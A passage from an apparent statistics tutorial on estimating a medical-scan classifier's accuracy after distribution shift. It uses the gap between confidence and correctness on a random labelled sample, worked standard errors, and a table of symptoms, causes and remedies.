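Averaging confidence minus correctness over a randomly chosen, labeled sample of target inputs gives an unbiased estimate of the signed gap on the target, whatever kind of shift has occurred. Random selection is essential. If the hospital labels only the scans that a doctor has already queried, it will measure the gap on unusually difficult cases.

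In case A, the difference between confidence and correctness is −0.05 for a correct prediction at 0.95 and +0.95 for a wrong one, and so on for the other two confidence values. Its mean is 0.215 and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.2598-0.215^2}=0.46,$$

where 0.2598 is the mean of the squared differences. The standard error with $m$ labels is this figure divided by $\sqrt m$. With 50 labels it is 6.5 points, so a gap of 21.5 points is more than three standard errors from zero and would be hard to miss. With 200 labels it is 3.3 points. A gap of five points could easily go unnoticed with 50 labels, and measuring any gap to within five points either way, with 95% confidence, would take about 330.

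Subtracting the measured gap corrects AC:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}=\mathrm{AC}-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}(s_i-C_i),$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if labelled prediction $i$ is correct and 0 if not. Suppose the hospital labels 200 scans, and the classifier has a mean confidence of 0.74 on them and gets 104 right. The measured gap is $0.74-0.52=0.22$. If AC over all the scans is 0.755, the corrected estimate is 0.535.

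The hospital could instead have used the accuracy on the labelled scans, 0.52. The corrected estimate adds to this the mean confidence on all the scans minus the mean confidence on the labelled ones, $0.755-0.74=0.015$. The addition adjusts for the labelled sample, which happened to contain slightly too few confident predictions.

This adjustment gains little in case A. The table gives the standard errors in points, assuming the target dataset is much larger than the sample.

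| Labels | Corrected AC | Accuracy on the labelled sample alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

With 200 labels, the correction reduces the standard error about as much as 33 extra labels would. The gain depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a classifier had confidence 0.99 on every correct answer and 0.50 on every wrong one, the correction would nearly halve the standard error, as would having almost four times as many labels. If every prediction had the same confidence, the correction would change nothing. If the confidences in case A varied as much as they do but were unrelated to correctness, the correction would increase the standard error with 200 labels to 3.8 points.

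This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which combines a small labelled sample with a model's predictions on many unlabelled cases. The labels remove the bias, and the predictions can reduce the variance. Some versions multiply the confidences by a factor estimated from the data. When confidence is uninformative, the factor is close to zero, and the estimate is close to the accuracy on the labelled sample. In case A the best factor is almost exactly 1.

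The correction applies only to the data the sample came from. If the hospital replaces its scanner, it needs a new sample.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A source gap remains after calibration | Too few labels for the fit, or a correction that is too simple | Add source labels, try another calibration method, or use DoC |
| Source ECE is large but the gap is near zero | Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel | Recalibrate until the gap is small at each confidence value |
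| Estimates rank the test shifts correctly but are many points off | Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy | Fit a regression on similar labelled shifts and test it on others |
| AC and ATC differ by several points | The mix of confidences has changed, and the two methods weight the change differently | Label a sample; don't assume that the truth lies between them |
| The inputs have changed but AC and ATC stay near the source accuracy | Either the change is harmless, or easy and hard inputs get the same confidence | Label a sample, or use importance weighting if source and target overlap |
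| The share of positive predictions changes sharply | A change in class frequencies, or more false alarms | Correct for label shift only if each class looks the same as before; otherwise label a sample |
| Many inputs lie far from the source data | Faulty preprocessing, new equipment or new kinds of case | Fix any fault, then report a range or have people handle those inputs |
| The labelled accuracy lies far outside a narrow interval | Overconfidence on the target, or errors that occur in clusters | Subtract the measured gap, and sample patients or customers instead of single cases |
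| The labelled sample shows a large gap but the inputs look unchanged | Concept shift | Retrain on recent labels and keep labelling a random sample |
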